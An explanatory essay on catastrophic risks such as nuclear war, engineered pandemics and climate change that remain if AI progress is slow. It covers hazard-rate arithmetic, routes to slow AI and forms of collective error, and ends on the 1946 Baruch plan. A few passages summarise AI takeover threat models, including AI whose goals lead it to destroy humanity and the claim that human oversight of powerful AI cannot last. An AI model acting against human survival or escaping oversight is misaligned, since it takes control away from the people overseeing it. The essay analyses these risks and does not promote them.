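# Catastrophic risks that remain when AI progress is slow

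## What the claim says

Slow progress in artificial intelligence (AI) would not by itself make the world safe. Humanity already has other ways to cause a catastrophe and often makes poor collective decisions about them, so it is exposed to its own mistakes for longer if advanced AI takes longer to arrive.

Several authors developed this argument. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew one of its central distinctions, between risks that build up over time and risks that come with a change, in *Superintelligence* (2014), though *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, notes that some mentions of the idea are older than the book. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued more broadly that since the first atomic bomb test in 1945 humanity has had enormous destructive power without matching wisdom or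 restraint, and that within a few centuries it will either acquire them or succumb. McAleese (2022) then applied the distinction to AI in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* He points out that if only the dangers of AI mattered, the obvious strategy would be to delay it for as long as possible, but other dangers remain during the delay.

The claim is about a slow-AI world, a possible future in which AI far more capable than humans arrives many decades from now or never.

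### The terms

A global catastrophe is an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a few years, which at today's population means more than 800 million people. The 1918 influenza, which killed perhaps 3 to 6% of the world's people, falls short of this threshold. Covid-19 falls much further short, even if it killed more than 25 million people, as Ord thinks possible in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from about early 2024. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, sets a lower threshold, using "catastrophe" for cases with millions of deaths or more.

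An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have achieved. Ord defines an existential risk as one that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". The forum post *what is existential security* lists three forms this could take, which are extinction, a collapse with no recovery, and a dystopia with no way out. Defining the catastrophe simply as extinction would be too imprecise, because extinction would be catastrophic only if it came early. As Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will die out at some point whatever it does, if only because the universe will eventually run down.

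A global catastrophe can fall far short of an existential one. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* describes even the world wars and the great plagues as "mere ripples" from the standpoint of the species as a whole, since none of them decided its long-term fate. Ord says there is no known scientific pathway from an all-out nuclear war with current arsenals to human extinction, and no solid account of how such a war would permanently end civilisation. So someone can accept that a slow-AI world would be very dangerous in the global sense and still doubt that it would be dangerous in the existential sense. Definitions also vary. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of meaningful human choice, but leave out a future where AI systems merely hold political control.

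A collective error is a harmful outcome that many people or institutions produce together through their decisions, and that most of them would reject on reflection. It can happen without anyone being malicious or stupid. Cappelen and colleagues describe the race to build AI as a collective error. Each developer stands to gain a great deal by continuing, everyone bears the risk, and a developer who stops doesn't remove the risk its rivals create. All of them may therefore agree that a system is too dangerous and build it anyway. An arms race between states can work the same way. A terrorist's attack with a pathogen is deliberate harm, not a collective error, but the long series of decisions that left the pathogen within reach might well be one.

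### How a yearly hazard accumulates

The hazard rate of a catastrophe is the chance per year that it happens, if it has not happened yet. Call this chance p. The chance of getting through one year is then 1 − p. If the rate stays the same and each year is independent of the last, the chance of getting through T years is (1 − p)^T, and the chance that the catastrophe happens at some point in those years is

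1 − (1 − p)^T

Even a tolerable-sounding rate of 0.1% a year adds up to a risk of about 3% over 30 years and about 9.5% over 100 years. The rates in this table are illustrations, not estimates of any real danger.

| Hazard rate per year | Over 30 years | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 3.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 26% | 63% | more than 99.9% |

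When the total probability is small, it roughly equals the annual rate multiplied by the number of years. Over long periods this approximation fails because it eventually gives a probability above 100%, while the formula gives one that approaches 100% but never exceeds it.

If the yearly risk never falls, however, the total risk does approach certainty. A falling rate can keep the total low, which is why Ord's notion of existential security, a condition in which existential risk "is low and stays low", does not require zero risk. As *what is existential security* explains, the yearly risk must either keep trending downwards or stay roughly stable at an extremely low level. Suppose it starts at 0.1% and shrinks by 2% of its value every year. The total over all future time then stays just under 5%, because the yearly risks have a finite sum. A world that steadily improves its defences can therefore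 wait a very long time for advanced AI with only a modest total risk.

Uncertainty about the annual rate lowers the long-run chance of catastrophe if the average rate stays the same. If the true rate is equally likely to be 0.02% or 0.18% a year, the average is 0.1%, but the chance of catastrophe over 1,000 years is about 51%, compared with 63% for a known rate of 0.1%. The chance is lower because the rate may be 0.02%, and at that rate the world would probably avoid catastrophe for the whole period. Over a single century the two figures are close (9.2% and 9.5%), so the simple formula is accurate enough for the spans that matter to AI policy, and the main difficulty is estimating p.

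Ord uses the same reasoning in reverse to set an upper limit on the risk from natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Humanity has lasted about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. In AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020), he observes that a natural risk of 1% per century would have left it very little chance of surviving this long. The formula puts that chance at about two in a billion. The record for nuclear weapons is much less informative, because they have existed for only 81 years. Even at a risk of 1% a year, the chance of going 81 years without a nuclear catastrophe would be about 44%. Avoiding one so far therefore rules out only the most extreme estimates of the risk.

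The formula describes state risk, which accumulates for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition. The usual example is an asteroid impact, which, without any effort at deflection, is more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2029. Humanity incurs transition risk once, when it passes from one condition to another. Bostrom calls this step risk, and the standard example is the arrival of superhuman AI. McAleese describes a spike in risk when that AI arrives, after which total risk probably stops rising, because either the catastrophe has happened or an aligned AI (one that reliably does what its developers or users intend, within acceptable limits) can prevent other catastrophes. A longer transition is not necessarily riskier, and the EA Forum entry finds no general presumption for either hurrying or postponing one.

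Background risk is the total state risk from every source other than advanced AI. Most of the disagreement over the claim is about how large this risk is and whether it is rising or falling.

### The argument in four premises

Put in order, the argument runs like this:

1. Humanity already has, or will soon have, means of catastrophe that do not depend on AI.
2. Its decisions about those means are unreliable.
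3. Slow AI progress does not remove them.
4. A longer wait for advanced AI therefore means a longer exposure to them.

It is hard to deny that the means exist in the case of nuclear weapons. Warhead stockpiles had been falling since 1986, but by early 2024 Ord thought an increase was the most likely course. For engineered pathogens, the claim depends more on the words "will soon have". Ord worries that new biotechnology techniques quickly become usable by people with less skill and more basic laboratories; very few people want to cause a pandemic, but the chance that someone does cause one grows with the number who could. The evidence for judging this premise is physical and biological, and concerns what a large nuclear war would do to the climate and harvests, and what a designed disease could do that a natural one has not. Slower dangers need evidence from economics and political history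 on whether a long stagnation or a bad regime could ever become permanent.

Decisions can be more or less unreliable, and the record is mixed. Ord had written in *The Precipice* that a clear and present danger would unite humanity. He reports that during Covid-19 the unity lasted a few months before opinion split along existing national and political lines. People who work on biosecurity had expected panic to bring a burst of spending, followed by neglect. Ord says that even the burst didn't come, and that spending against future pandemics was disappointing in Britain and worse in the United States. He was also surprised by how little changed in gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more deadly or more transmissible, given that credible investigations were about evenly split on whether the pandemic began with a laboratory escape.

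But the same talk also contains good evidence on the other side, which a sceptic can fairly use to argue that institutions are not hopeless. Scientists produced several Covid vaccines within a year, when the expert consensus had been that it would take at least a couple of years. Greenhouse gas emissions are heading for somewhere between the two lower of the four pathways that researchers originally drew up, well away from the worst, on which many of the direst predictions rest. Ord credits this partly to human action. Another part of the good news on climate comes only from better knowledge. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, so the extremes now look less probable.

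The argument holds even if institutions are usually competent, as long as they occasionally fail where one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. The accumulation formula applies to these occasional failures. A government that handles 99 out of 100 crises well has an excellent record, but it is still in trouble if the one it mishandles involves nuclear weapons. The relevant evidence is therefore the record of near-disasters, along with research on how groups choose courses of action that their own members doubt.

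The third premise, that slow AI leaves the other dangers in place, is close to a truism. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge in one footnote that reaching the far future also means surviving threats such as nuclear war and pandemics, and in another that sophisticated AI might make destruction by other means less likely even as it adds its own risk. McAleese expects that an aligned superintelligence could eliminate all further existential risks. On that view, slow AI progress delays protection from the other dangers.

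Slow AI does not remove these dangers, but other things might. Ord is enthusiastic about sequencing methods that could detect an unknown pathogen in waste water before anyone falls ill, and about filtration and germicidal light that clean the air in shared buildings. None of these requires superhuman AI. More modest AI tools, which would still be plentiful if progress were slow, might help too, but they might also do harm. Ord worries that language models enable more people to make a biological weapon, and if he is right, slower AI progress removes one factor that worsens a danger AI did not create. Evidence on what present-day systems add to the older threats could support or weaken the premise that slow AI leaves these dangers in place.

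The final premise, about exposure, follows from the arithmetic for any state risk. The best objection to it is that state risk may be the smaller part of the problem. Natural dangers are mostly state risks, and they are tiny. Human-made dangers are far larger, and the EA Forum entry concludes from this that most existential risk comes from moving into new conditions rather than remaining in existing ones. If so, waiting by itself adds less risk than the table above might suggest. McAleese partly answers this objection by counting nuclear war, a human-made danger, among the risks that accumulate. A delay in AI would also give other hazardous technologies, such as advanced synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology, time to arrive first, and humanity would have to make those transitions without an aligned AI to help. How much risk a long wait adds, through both years of exposure and extra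 transitions, is an empirical question, and Ord's estimates of the separate risks are the usual starting point. Delay may also give people more time to make AI safe, and models of AI timing weigh that benefit against the added risk.

### Three reasons AI might be slow

Slow AI progress is hypothetical at present. METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, found in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that this length had been doubling every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Haggstrom, in *How humanity could survive the AI crisis*, calls the pace very rapid and thinks that AI systems improving themselves could speed it up further. Still, some people forecast slow progress, and others now want it as a policy. It could also come about in a way that nobody wants, and these three routes would lead to very different worlds.

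One route is what Cappelen and colleagues call a technical plateau, in which scientific barriers keep AI from ever becoming extremely powerful. Some defenders of this view doubt that intelligence is a single quantity that could rise without limit. Others argue that larger language models will not learn to plan, or that developers will run short of human writing to train them on. The three philosophers are unconvinced. They think AI systems may come to improve AI systems, and that AI could be dangerous without being superhuman. Millions of machines with roughly human abilities, in charge of much of the economy and many weapons, could be threat enough. They add that these obstacles look more relevant to the next few decades than to the next few millennia.

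That last point matters because their horizon is a few thousand years. They would count a barrier that gave way after fifty years as a failed plateau, but AI progress would still have been slow during those years. Haggstrom accepts that steep growth curves tend to flatten eventually, and he describes a similar case in which an obstacle delays superintelligence until 2070 and researchers use the time to make it safe. That is 44 years from 2026, and a background hazard of 0.1% a year would add up to 4.3% over that period. A technical obstacle would not by itself make governments wiser, and it would leave their weapons, rivalries and ways of making decisions as they are, which makes this the clearest case for the claim.

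A second route is a deliberate, coordinated slowdown in which humanity bans AI research. If the ban is permanent, the result is a cultural plateau. The ban might cover only systems beyond today's, all machine learning, or, in the most radical version, programming itself. Cappelen and colleagues argue that this would be difficult because there is no global agreement that AI threatens human existence, governments and companies are strongly tempted to continue, and each has a competitive reason to wait for the others to stop first. As evidence of the lack of agreement, they quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in an April 2024 interview, "We don't have clear and present danger." His position has since moved. In September 2026 he published an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with him. Pacing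 is much less than the moratorium Haggstrom wants, which would last indefinitely or until developers could properly guarantee that it was safe to continue.

The paper suggests that accidents could still bring about a ban, by convincing people of the danger and giving rival governments an obvious limit to agree on. Reactor accidents, for example, did much to hold back the construction of nuclear power plants. But cars kill over a million people a year and air pollution kills roughly seven million, and there is no general ban on either. No lesson learned from an accident has yet guided the development of a technology for a thousand years.

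Success in slowing AI would be evidence about background risk. States that could negotiate, verify and keep such an agreement would have shown that they can cooperate, and they could do the same on warheads and pathogens. The premise about unreliable decisions would then look weaker than it does now. Cappelen and colleagues briefly mention a darker possibility, that the people in power might ban further AI because it threatens a status quo that favours them, and so entrench their own authority. The result could be lock-in, a state of affairs that becomes practically impossible to change.

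*AI Survival Stories* counts both plateaus as ways for humanity to survive. They are two of its four layers of protection: a technical plateau, a cultural plateau, AI whose goals do not lead it to destroy humanity, and oversight good enough to catch AI whose goals do. Humanity perishes only if all four fail. If each layer has a 50% chance of working when the ones before it have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5^4, or 6.25%. On the same numbers, 75% of all futures end in one of the two plateaus, which is four fifths of the futures that count as survival. In all of these, humanity still faces nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, without advanced AI to help. The paper notes that a fuller model would subtract destruction by other causes, but does not calculate it. Over 3,000 years, well within the period the paper considers, a steady 0.1% annual risk adds up to a 95% chance of destruction.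 The paper argues that human oversight of powerful AI cannot last because small risks add up, and the same reasoning applies equally to a plateau.

The remaining route is disruption by war or economic collapse. It fits neither plateau, because neither a law of nature nor an agreement is holding AI back. The closest match in these taxonomies is a fourth category that Haggstrom says one might add to his own list, in which an ultra-lethal pandemic or some other catastrophe wipes out civilisation before AI can. The disruption could also be milder. Training large models depends on specialised chips that, as Cappelen and colleagues note, are scarce and extremely difficult to manufacture, so a war that closed a few factories could set AI back by years without killing close to a tenth of humanity.

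If AI were slow because a war had destroyed the world's chip factories, the slowness would be a symptom of the dangers at issue. War is a risk factor, something that makes catastrophes more likely or worse without being one itself, and the hazard rate in the following decades would probably be higher than if research had stalled for technical reasons. How worried to be when AI is slow therefore depends on why it is slow. A treaty would be grounds for some optimism about other risks, a technical obstacle would leave the estimate of background risk about the same, and a war would raise it.

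## How groups make catastrophic decisions

Groups can make bad decisions about dangerous things in several ways, and a cure for one kind of failure may do nothing for another or make it worse. Imagine a village of twenty households that share a well. If every household pumps as much as it likes, the well runs dry, although all of them would have preferred a limit that applied to everyone. This is a coordination failure. If one household wrongly believes that drilling deeper will improve the supply and hits salt water, it spoils the well for the nineteen others, who thought the idea foolish. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. If a surveyor mistakenly certifies water containing arsenic as safe, the whole village drinks it because of a shared false belief. If the village maintains a clean, plentiful well but forbids one caste to drink from it, its values are mistaken.

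Wells also fail through malice and bad luck. A poisoner intends the harm, while the four errors can happen without anyone intending it. An earthquake that cracks the well's lining is bad luck if the villagers had taken the precautions that their knowledge justified. But if they knew about the fault line and left the well unreinforced because each household waited for another to pay, that was a coordination failure, and it would have been one even if no earthquake had happened.

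### Coordination failure

Economists model this kind of failure as a public-goods game, in which each player can pay for something that benefits everyone or leave the others to pay. For example, twenty countries might each choose whether to pollute. Polluting earns a country 10 units of income and does 1 unit of damage to every country, including the polluter.

| Other countries that pollute | Result for a country that pollutes | Result for a country that refrains |
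|---|---|---|
| 0 | +9 | 0 |
| 10 | −1 | −10 |
| 19 | −10 | −19 |

In every row, a country is 9 units better off if it pollutes than if it refrains. All twenty therefore pollute, and each ends up with −10 instead of the 0 it would have had if all had refrained. The governments already understand this, so explaining the table to them would not change the outcome.

A loss of 10 is bad but not ruinous. Ruin becomes possible if every country loses a further 100 once a certain number of countries pollute. If everyone knows that the threshold is fifteen polluters and fourteen are already polluting, the next country would gain 9 and lose 100, so it holds back. But if nobody knows the threshold, and any number from one to twenty is equally likely, each extra polluter adds a 5% chance of ruin. The polluter's own expected loss from this is 5, so it still has an expected gain of 4. If countries act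 on expected gains, all twenty pollute, and ruin is certain because the threshold is at most twenty.

Climate change fits this game fairly well. In November 2026, Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) estimated that current policies would lead to about 2.7°C of warming by 2100, within a range of 2.2 to 3.4°C. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates 2.8°C, according to the Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). Exceeding the 1.5°C limit that governments set in the 2015 Paris Agreement is now unavoidable. To exceed it by as little as possible, they would have to cut emissions by 18% between 2025 and 2030. Their pledges, if kept, would cut emissions by 5 to 8%, as Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) explains.

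Some countries have also behaved much as the table predicts. The United States has left the Paris Agreement, and in 2025 its emissions grew by 133 million tonnes, far more than any other country's, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century*. The gap between countries' pledges and what their policies would achieve appeared to narrow this year, largely because UNEP dropped the American pledge from its calculations, according to the Mail & Guardian.

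The game also wrongly predicts that nobody would cut emissions. Global emissions grew by 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 but by only 0.8% a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief. National commitments lowered projected warming by about one degree in the five years after the Paris Agreement, but progress then stalled, according to La Opinión's *Cinco años sin avances*. Fossil carbon emissions may fall by 0.4% this year, according to an estimate in LBC's *World faces ‘irrecoverable overshoot’ on warming without rapid action*, which attributes the fall partly to the spread of solar and wind power and partly to the conflict with Iran.

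Cheap technology probably explains part of the difference between the game and how countries actually behave. If clean energy brought the cost of refraining below 1 unit, each country would refrain in its own interest, without a treaty. Something like this has begun in electricity, where clean sources met all the growth in world demand in 2025, according to Climate Action Tracker. Some obstacles to climate policy also have causes other than coordination failure. For example, if Donald Trump believes his claim that climate change is a hoax, he is acting on a false belief.

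Extreme warming looks less likely than it did a few years ago, partly because scientists have narrowed their estimates of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. When Ord wrote *The Precipice*, there seemed to be about a one in six chance that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would cause more than 4.5°C of warming, and he thought much of the existential risk from climate change came from that possibility. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change now thinks it 95% likely that a doubling would cause less than 5°C.

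Further warming could destabilise the ice sheets of Greenland and West Antarctica, transform the Amazon rainforest and disrupt the Atlantic currents that carry heat northwards, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *UNEP 1.5°C warming threshold to be exceeded within the next few years* (2026). These losses would be immense, but most would unfold too slowly to count as a global catastrophe. Climate Action Tracker puts deaths in Europe last summer at more than 50,000, and a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would kill about 16,000 times as many. Climate change is a clear example of coordination failure, but it is doubtful as a global catastrophe and may matter more as a risk factor, by causing hunger and conflict.

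Governments did much better with the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were drifting upwards and destroying ozone. British scientists reported severe seasonal ozone loss over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs. They later tightened it to a near-total phase-out, and every member of the United Nations has ratified it.

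The Montreal Protocol held partly because cooperation was relatively easy. American officials estimated that even if the United States gave up CFCs alone, the benefit to the country from preventing skin cancers would far exceed the cost. A few companies made most CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the substitutes.

The treaty changed the payoffs for countries with less to gain. Members restricted trade in CFCs, and in products containing them, with countries that stayed out. Suppose that trade between any two of the twenty countries is worth 1 unit to each, and that members of a treaty trade only with one another. When fifteen have joined, a country outside has only four trading partners, and joining would give it fifteen. It would gain 11 units of trade and give up the 9 it makes from polluting, so it joins. With only five members, the same country would stay out. A treaty of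 this kind is hard to start but stable once enough countries belong.

The Montreal Protocol also gave poorer countries ten extra years and, from the early 1990s, money to help them switch. Scientists could also detect cheating by measuring the gases in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted.

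Fossil fuels are a much harder case because they still supply most of the world's energy, and a trade ban against every large emitter would badly hurt the countries that imposed it. The ozone treaty shows that states can solve a global coordination problem when the solution is cheap, cheating is easy to detect and refusing to join is expensive.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even if every country cared only about the common good, one could still do something terrible by mistake. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty nations that are each able to cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits outweigh the harms and sprays, cooling the planet by almost a degree. They also give a smaller, real example from 1859, when the landowner Thomas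 Austin released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia. Many other people could have done so and hadn't. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

If each of n actors has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a harmful act beneficial, and they judge independently, the chance that none of them acts is 0.9^n. Someone acts with probability

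1 − 0.9^n

which is 41% for five actors and 88% for twenty. It is the same arithmetic that makes a yearly hazard accumulate, with actors in place of years.

The paper derives the individual chance of error from a simple model. An act has a true value V, and each actor sees V plus a random error. If the act is harmful, V is negative, and an actor mistakes it for a good one with probability p = 1 − F(−V), where F(x) is the chance that the error is no greater than x. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, an act worth −1 looks beneficial to about 16% of actors, so there is an even chance that at least one of four actors does it. An act worth −3 looks beneficial to only about one actor in 740, and the chance that any of twenty actors does it is less than 3%. Well-meaning actors are therefore unlikely to do something obviously catastrophic by mistake. They are much more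 likely to do a harmful act when the harm is small compared with their uncertainty about it, which is common with new technology.

In this model, the most optimistic judgment decides the outcome, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high. This can happen even if no one is selfish or generally biased towards action. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, because the winning bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

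The curse also works in reverse when any member of a group can block something good. Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution. If each had a 10% chance of wrongly thinking a beneficial resolution harmful, the Council would block it 41% of the time, even if all five voted purely for the common good. The members also have their own interests, which can lead them to veto beneficial resolutions.

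Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the bias. They suggest several ways to do this, such as sharing evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. Sharing often helps, but people who have seen the same evidence may still disagree, and sometimes the information is itself dangerous. For example, scientists who accidentally made an airborne form of HIV couldn't safely consult everyone who might have an opinion about publishing it.

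Actors can also correct for the curse without communicating. An actor whose decision will make the difference should assume that it is the most optimistic of the group and lower its estimate of the act's value, as a sensible bidder does at an auction. In one version of the model, a single actor could proceed if its estimate is above zero, but each of two actors should proceed only if its estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* criticises people who treat the curse as a flaw in all collective action, when it depends on how the actors reason. That seems right, but it is of limited help, because correcting for the curse requires an estimate of how many others could act, and Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people can usually do the calculation.

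Their simpler proposal is that people keep their own opinions but let the group decide. In the model, if five actors each have a 10% chance of error, a majority vote is wrong less than 1% of the time, compared with a 41% chance that at least one actor is wrong. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the bias, though few groups would accept it. American microbiologists took a more practical approach in 1974, when they paused research that combined DNA from different organisms until scientists could discuss its safety. The scientists agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference the following February. Some biologists now urge similar restraint over mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules.

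However, it isn't obvious who should vote. If only those able to act can vote, this excludes anyone who thought the project was a bad idea and never built the means to do it. National laws help within a country but may only shift the problem to governments, because the most enthusiastic government can still permit what all the others forbid.

A more basic objection is that the same rule can block good acts. When Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the American war in Vietnam was, most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. If he had imagined a vote among those colleagues and followed the result, he would have kept quiet. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes an admission in the paper that proposed the rule, which is that the rule might not have done well if people had followed it throughout history. Much of what now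 counts as progress began with dissidents whose contemporaries opposed them.

Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successful mavericks better than the harmful ones, and that a wider electorate might have sided with Ellsberg. They add that earlier societies strongly discouraged independent thought, so the unilateralist's curse may have pushed them closer to the right amount of it. That pressure against independent thought may be weak in modern science, which rewards originality.

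The objection is strong against conformity as a general rule but weaker for acts that nobody can undo. If a group wrongly holds back a useful experiment, someone can run it next year, but nobody can recall a self-spreading organism after its release. A strict rule for irreversible acts and a loose one for everything else would keep most of the benefit of mavericks, though the strict rule would still do harm when it delayed urgent protection against some other danger.

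### Shared false belief

Voting protects a group from its most mistaken member, but only if most of the others are right. The classic argument for trusting the majority is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that a question has a correct answer and that each voter independently has the same chance, above one half, of finding it. The majority's chance of being right then approaches certainty as the group grows. Similarly, a coin slightly biased towards heads might land mostly tails over a few tosses, but this becomes very unlikely over enough tosses.

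If 101 independent voters are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if there is a 20% chance that one misleading source, such as a faulty safety test, leads them all to the wrong answer, the majority's accuracy falls to 80% of 98%, or about 78%. Adding voters barely helps, because the new voters would be misled too. Even a million voters would be right only 80% of the time.

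A secret ballot doesn't prevent shared mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake because they saw the same evidence, learned the same methods or worked in the same noisy room. The entry recommends dropping the conclusion that huge crowds are infallible. In a more realistic version of the jury theorem, larger groups still do better, but their accuracy levels off at roughly the chance that the evidence points the right way.

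Voters may also copy one another, and even a little copying can make the majority much less accurate. In one model in the literature, each voter has some chance of adopting an opinion leader's judgment. Suppose the leader and 100 other voters are each right 60% of the time when they judge for themselves. If nobody copies, the majority is right 98% of the time. If each of the others has a 10% chance of copying the leader, that falls to about 90%. If the chance is 30%, it falls to about 62%, barely better than the leader's own 60%. Most voters still judge for themselves in that last case, but when the leader is wrong, the copied votes usually make the majority wrong too.

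These results complicate the advice to share evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, deliberation gives each person more sources but makes the members of a group more alike. A committee that circulates one good report may prevent a rash act by its most optimistic member, but if the report is wrong, it will mislead the whole committee. Twenty actors who all rely on the same judgment have a 10% chance of doing something harmful, compared with 88% if they judge separately, but when the shared judgment is wrong, none of them will object.

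Ord says epidemiologists underestimated how well diseases can spread through the air until they learned otherwise from the Covid-19 pandemic. There were many of them, and they had every reason to want the truth, but experts with similar training and the same textbooks are less independent than their number suggests. A second opinion is much more useful when it comes from someone who used a different method.

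### Mistaken values

A well-coordinated and well-informed group can also do something monstrous. Between the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries, European and American traders forced about 12.5 million Africans onto ships bound across the Atlantic, and nearly two million died on the way. Investors spread their risks, clerks kept careful books and insurers covered the voyages. In 1781 the crew of the British ship *Zong* threw more than 130 captives overboard. The ship's owners claimed insurance money for them as lost cargo, and a jury found for the owners. Judges later ordered a new trial of the insurance claim, but nobody was ever charged with murder.

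The remedies for the other errors would have done little against slavery. Slave-trading states could have coordinated perfectly and run a larger trade. A principle of conformity would have restrained the early abolitionists. Better information would have helped somewhat, since defenders of slavery made false claims about Africans' abilities and plantation conditions, but many traders knew exactly what happened on their ships.

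We can call slavery an error, and not just a practice that later generations disliked, only if there is a standard that its supporters got wrong. The jury theorem has the same difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a majority can be right only if something other than the vote makes its answer correct, and that whether moral questions have such answers is controversial. If there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks, the slave traders were wrong about them, much as someone can be wrong about whether a well contains arsenic.

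The idea of moral error can still make sense without such facts. The entry allows that a society might create its own moral standards, and that these can determine what is correct as long as they exist before the decision. The founders of the United States declared in 1776 that all men are created equal, and by that standard the many signers who owned slaves were already in error when they signed.

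A collective error is one that most of those responsible would reject on reflection. Slavery fits this definition only if reflection requires them to have accurate information and to take seriously the possibility that they could have been enslaved themselves. Some planters reflected at length and wrote books defending slavery, but their incomes depended on that conclusion.

A group's decision also depends on whose judgment counts. Bostrom and colleagues raise the possibility that everyone affected by a decision should have a vote on it, even those with no power to carry it out. Enslaved people were a majority of the population in South Carolina and Mississippi in 1860, so a vote that included them would very probably have gone against slavery there.

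The judgment of later generations is useful evidence that a decision was wrong, but it isn't what makes the decision wrong. If a future society brought back slavery and condemned abolition, abolition still would not have been a mistake. People today may also have moral blind spots, and critics of factory farming think it is one. If lock-in makes mistaken values permanent, they can be an existential catastrophe without killing anyone.

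### When correction fails

The end of slavery is the best objection to a gloomy view of collective decisions. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 and slavery in most of its empire in 1833, and Brazil, the last country in the Americas to allow slavery, abolished it in 1888. Governments also phased out CFCs, and epidemiologists changed their minds about whether diseases spread through the air. A society that notices its mistakes becomes less likely to repeat them, so a calculation that assumes the same chance of error every year may be too pessimistic. But some dangers can't be noticed while people can still do something about them.

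Groups sometimes get feedback on their decisions too late to undo the damage. Every five years of carbon dioxide emissions at the present rate adds about 0.1°C to peak warming. To return to 1.5°C, humanity would have to remove about 320 billion tonnes of the gas from the atmosphere this century, according to the Mail & Guardian, or about eight years' worth of emissions. Even then, sea levels could keep rising and extinct species would not return, as Balkan Green Energy News notes. The feedback on ozone depletion almost came too late. Governments acted within two years of learning about the hole, but CFCs last for decades in the atmosphere, and scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover only around 2066.

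Some dangers arise so rarely that nobody gets any practice at handling them. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, about three quarters of officials will go through a thirty-year career without seeing it. Money spent on preparation will seem wasted to them, so officials who cut the budget will look prudent. Before Covid-19, Ord held the World Health Organization and the American Centers for Disease Control in very high regard, but he thought neither lived up to it in the pandemic. One explanation he had heard is that both could have managed such a crisis a generation earlier but lost the skill over decades of not needing it.

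Engineers and doctors can learn by trial and error because they survive their failures and can study them. Nobody could learn this way from a mistake that ended civilisation, which is one reason why nuclear rivalry is so hard to judge from its record. The same problem weakens the historical case for mavericks. The record would look fairly reassuring even if a unilateral act that killed everyone had been likely, because nobody would be left to record such an act. The remaining evidence is near misses, and many of those who know most about them, such as soldiers and laboratory staff, have good reasons to keep quiet.

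## Nuclear war

Nuclear weapons have left the fullest record of near-disasters, because governments have handled them for 81 years and have declassified many of the papers about what went wrong. Nobody has exploded one in war since August 1945, which is a better result than many people expected at the time. That is evidence against the premise that humanity makes bad decisions about technologies that could cause a catastrophe. The evidence for the premise is a failed attempt to prevent the arms race, several alarming incidents whose accounts vary in reliability, and a treaty system that has been breaking down.

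### The failure of 1946

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it had fewer than a dozen. A committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, two senior American officials, proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make bomb material. Its members thought inspection alone would fail, because a country could use much the same plants for power and for bombs. If no country could lawfully run such a plant, finding one would be enough to warn other countries, and they would have time to respond.

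Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman chose to present the plan, took a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He had added a rule that no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system of control was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. A treaty would first ban the weapons and require their destruction within three months, and controls would follow. His proposal kept the veto. The UN's atomic energy commission backed the American approach in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

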